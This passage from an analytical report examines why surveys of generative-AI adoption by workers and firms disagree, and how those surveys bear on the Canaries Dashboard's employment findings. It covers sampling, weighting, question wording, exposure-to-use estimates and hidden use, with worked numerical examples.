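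- **Period.** In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 23% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Hartley and colleagues' question has no time limit, and in December 2024 they found 30.1%. Someone who used ChatGPT for one report last spring could answer yes to the second question but not the first.
- **Dates.** The rates that Hartley and colleagues discuss end in 2025, while the other two surveys run into the spring of 2026. If use leveled off in late 2025 and then picked up, all three could be right.
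- **Sample.** Dynata's panel consists of people who sign up to take surveys, so a random draw from it isn't a random draw from the workforce. Hartley and colleagues weight the answers by characteristics such as age, education and race, but not by occupation. Suppose 70% of programmers and 25% of shop staff use AI. If one wave has 5% more shop staff and 5% fewer programmers than the last, measured use falls by more than 2 points, although nobody has changed their habits.

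Hartley and colleagues ask questions very similar to those of Bick, Blandin and Deming, so wording probably explains little of the difference between their results. Wording matters more for Gallup, whose measure includes occasional users and AI other than generative AI.

Chance alone is also unlikely to explain a large fall. With about 4,200 people in each wave, a change of more than roughly 2 points would be larger than chance usually produces in a truly random sample. But a change in who joins the panel could easily move the result by more than that.

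Hartley and colleagues note that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" also declined in late 2025. This is weak evidence that use fell, because regular users can open the apps without searching for them. The two rising surveys deserve more weight because their results agree despite different samples and their data are more recent. Overall, the evidence reasonably supports a slowdown in late 2025, but only weakly supports a decline.

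### What firms use now and in three years

In the winter of 2025–26, 78% of firms in the United States used AI, the highest share among the four original countries. The share was 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. In the United Kingdom, the only one of the four with an earlier survey, the share had risen from 61% in February–April 2025. At that rate, two otherwise identical surveys taken six months apart could differ by several points.

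In the newest data, American firms still use AI the most, and firms in Mexico and South Africa use it the least. Executives expect the differences between countries to narrow. Surveys of workers show similar differences. Hartley and colleagues found that in 2025, about 40% or more of workers used generative AI in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia, but fewer than 25% did in Italy, Canada and Japan.

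The next table combines the four-country averages with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's description of what the same firms expected.

| Type of AI | Firms using it | Expected change over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation with large language models | 41% | No increase |
| Data processing with machine learning | About 30% | Increase |
| Visual content creation | About 30% | Increase |
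| Image processing with machine learning | 20% | Increase |
| Robotics | 9% | Increase, relatively large |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3% | Increase, relatively large |

In the summer 2026 data, firms in most countries expected to use less generative AI, led by those in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. The largest gaps between current and expected use were in data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Firms expected overall AI use to grow only slightly, with a net 4% expecting to go from using none to using some. In the winter survey, they expected it to rise 6 points, from 69% to 75%.

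It seems unlikely that many companies are about to give up text generation just as the tools get better and cheaper. The wording of the question may explain the answers. The British executives first ticked the technologies they already used and were then asked which ones they "intend to make use of" over the next three years. Some may have taken this to mean new technologies and left out the ones they already had.

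The British results by industry fit this explanation:

| UK industry | Firms using AI now | Firms expecting to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and scientific | 87% | 84% |
| Finance and insurance | 86% | 80% |
| Information and communications | 83% | 79% |
| Real estate | 72% | 87% |
| Accommodation and food | 58% | 68% |

Expected use is lower than current use only in the three industries that use AI most. Few banks are likely to be planning to abandon every kind of AI by 2029. Executives may also expect to replace separate text tools with software that has AI built in, and not count that as text generation. The forecast decrease is therefore poor evidence of disappointment with generative AI. The researchers could test this by asking firms whether they expect to stop using each technology they ticked.

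The expected growth in robotics is harder to dismiss, though it starts from a low base and firms often install machines later than they plan. It also matters for the Canaries Dashboard, because the lab's exposure scores measure what language models can do and so rate warehouse and driving jobs as barely exposed. If robots and autonomous vehicles spread as executives expect, AI could start to reduce employment in the jobs that the dashboard uses for comparison. The employment gap between exposed workers and the comparison group would then narrow even if exposed workers' prospects hadn't improved.

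### Why the Census Bureau finds 20% and executives report 78%

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey puts AI use among American firms much lower, at 19.8% in the period ending May 3, 2026, according to the news site Your AI Reference (2026). The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Information companies led with 39.7%, followed by finance and insurance with 33.9%.

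The surveys differ partly because they weight firms differently. The Census Bureau's headline rate gives a corner shop as much weight as a supermarket chain, and most firms are tiny. Yotzov and colleagues weight firms by employment in every country except Australia, so a company with 500 workers counts a hundred times as much as one with five. A survey of workers gives a third rate, the share of workers who use AI. An invented town with ten employers shows how far apart the three rates can be.

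| Employer | Workers | Workers who use AI | Does the manager report using AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large company | 1,000 | 450 | Yes |
| One medium-sized company | 100 | 40 | No |
| One small firm | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Seven other small firms | 70 | 15 | No |

Two of the ten employers report using AI, or 20%. Those two employ 1,010 of the town's 1,180 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 86%. But only 510 workers, or 43%, use AI themselves. At the medium-sized company, 40 people use chatbots, but the manager doesn't regard this as the business using AI. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (2026), a Bank of Canada study, found a similar split among Canadian firms in December 2025, with widespread personal use but limited use in operations.

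Weighting can't explain the whole gap in the real data. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census Bureau's rate is 37%. Weighting its results by employment would therefore give a figure below 37%, or slightly above it if the very largest firms use AI much more than others. That would still leave a gap of about 40 percentage points between the two surveys.

Differences in the questions probably account for much of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues show executives a list that includes robots and machine learning, which can remind them of tools they might not otherwise think of as AI. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. The respondents also differ. Senior executives who volunteer for a monthly panel may run better-informed or more modern firms than average, although Yotzov and colleagues show that their panels track national sales and employment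 well.

Estimates of AI use for work ranged from about 5% to 40% in a review of 16 surveys from around mid-2024, cited in a Federal Reserve (2026) note. Trends within one survey are therefore more reliable than comparisons between surveys, as long as the method stays the same. The Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, as Gowder points out in a summary of the note, so its recent rates aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

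The Census data also allow a small test of firms' forecasts. In December 2025, 18% of firms used AI, and 21% expected to within six months. By May, 19.8% did, so adoption grew a bit more than half as much as firms had predicted. If firms' three-year forecasts are off in the same way, the dashboard overstates future use of the technologies that firms expect to add.

### From exposure to use

Adoption surveys can show whether people say they use AI in the jobs that score high on exposure. Hartley and colleagues compared use with exposure across broad occupational groups and found this relationship:

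predicted share of workers using AI = 0.16 + 0.55 × exposure score

About 27% of workers would use AI in an occupation with an exposure score of 0.2, compared with 60% in one with a score of 0.8. Bick and colleagues found a slightly steeper slope, 0.67. These results support the lab's use of exposure scores to sort occupations but also show its limits, since four in ten workers in a highly exposed occupation would not use AI.

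Managers use AI far more than their exposure predicts, and office and administrative staff use it far less. The low use among administrative staff matters for the Canaries Dashboard because many of their jobs are in the most exposed quintile. If employment of young clerks is falling although few clerks use AI, either their employers have automated the work directly or something else is reducing the need for clerks. Bick and colleagues conclude in their Washington Center for Equitable Growth column that understanding why some workers adopt AI and others don't may matter as much as knowing what the technology can do.

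Surveys of use can also make employment results easier to interpret. Hartley and colleagues predict each occupation's AI use from its exposure score, then test whether job postings fell more after ChatGPT's release where predicted use was higher. Each additional 10 points of predicted use was associated with a 2.7% relative decline in postings. The margin of error runs from about an 8% decline to a 3% increase, so the estimate is compatible with no effect. Because predicted use is calculated from exposure alone, the conversion changes only the units and adds no evidence about whether AI caused the change in postings.

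The researchers avoided using reported adoption directly because a firm's other troubles could cause both AI use and job losses. The same problem affects the studies of firms that adopt AI, and better survey data on who uses AI would not remove it.

Adoption alone is also weak evidence of an effect on jobs. More than 90% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said that AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three, they expect it to reduce employment by 0.7% on average. Some of the British executives who expected a reduction also said how it would happen, and they expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people. That matches the pattern in the payroll records, though the executives' expectations cover staff of all ages.

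### Light use, heavy use and hidden use

Light and heavy users count the same in most of these figures, as in the federal surveys of firms, but the dashboard has some data on frequency. Nearly 90% of people who use generative AI use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. Since 62% of adults use it at all, about 16% of adults are daily users.

Workers still spend a modest amount of time using AI on the job. Yotzov and colleagues report that American employees surveyed in December 2025 used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, counting nonusers as zero. If about 40% of them used it, users averaged 4.5 hours, close to the median of five hours that Hartley and colleagues found. Executives averaged 1.5 hours. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most businesses use AI lightly or not at all.

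Hours are an imperfect measure too. A person may spend ten minutes giving instructions to an AI agent that then works for an afternoon. As agents improve, people could spend less time with AI while it does more work. Usage logs can show more about the tasks, but only for one company's customers.

Surveys miss some AI use, which makes reported use too low. The lab warns that people may not think of spell checking, autocomplete or AI built into other software as generative AI. Employees may also hide their use from an employer who forbids it, or not know that a program they rely on contains a language model. Other people may exaggerate their use, since employers now reward it.

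The surveys of workers can also miss AI that replaces employees, which matters most for research on jobs. If a company lets AI answer its customers' calls, no employee needs to use the system, and the people it replaced no longer answer questions about their job there. Suppose 40 of 100 workers use AI and 10 of those 40 then lose their jobs to it. The share of workers who use AI falls from 40% to 33%, or 30 of the remaining 90. Job losses are far too small for this to explain the late-2025 dip, but measured adoption at work could fall if AI began to replace many of its heaviest users.
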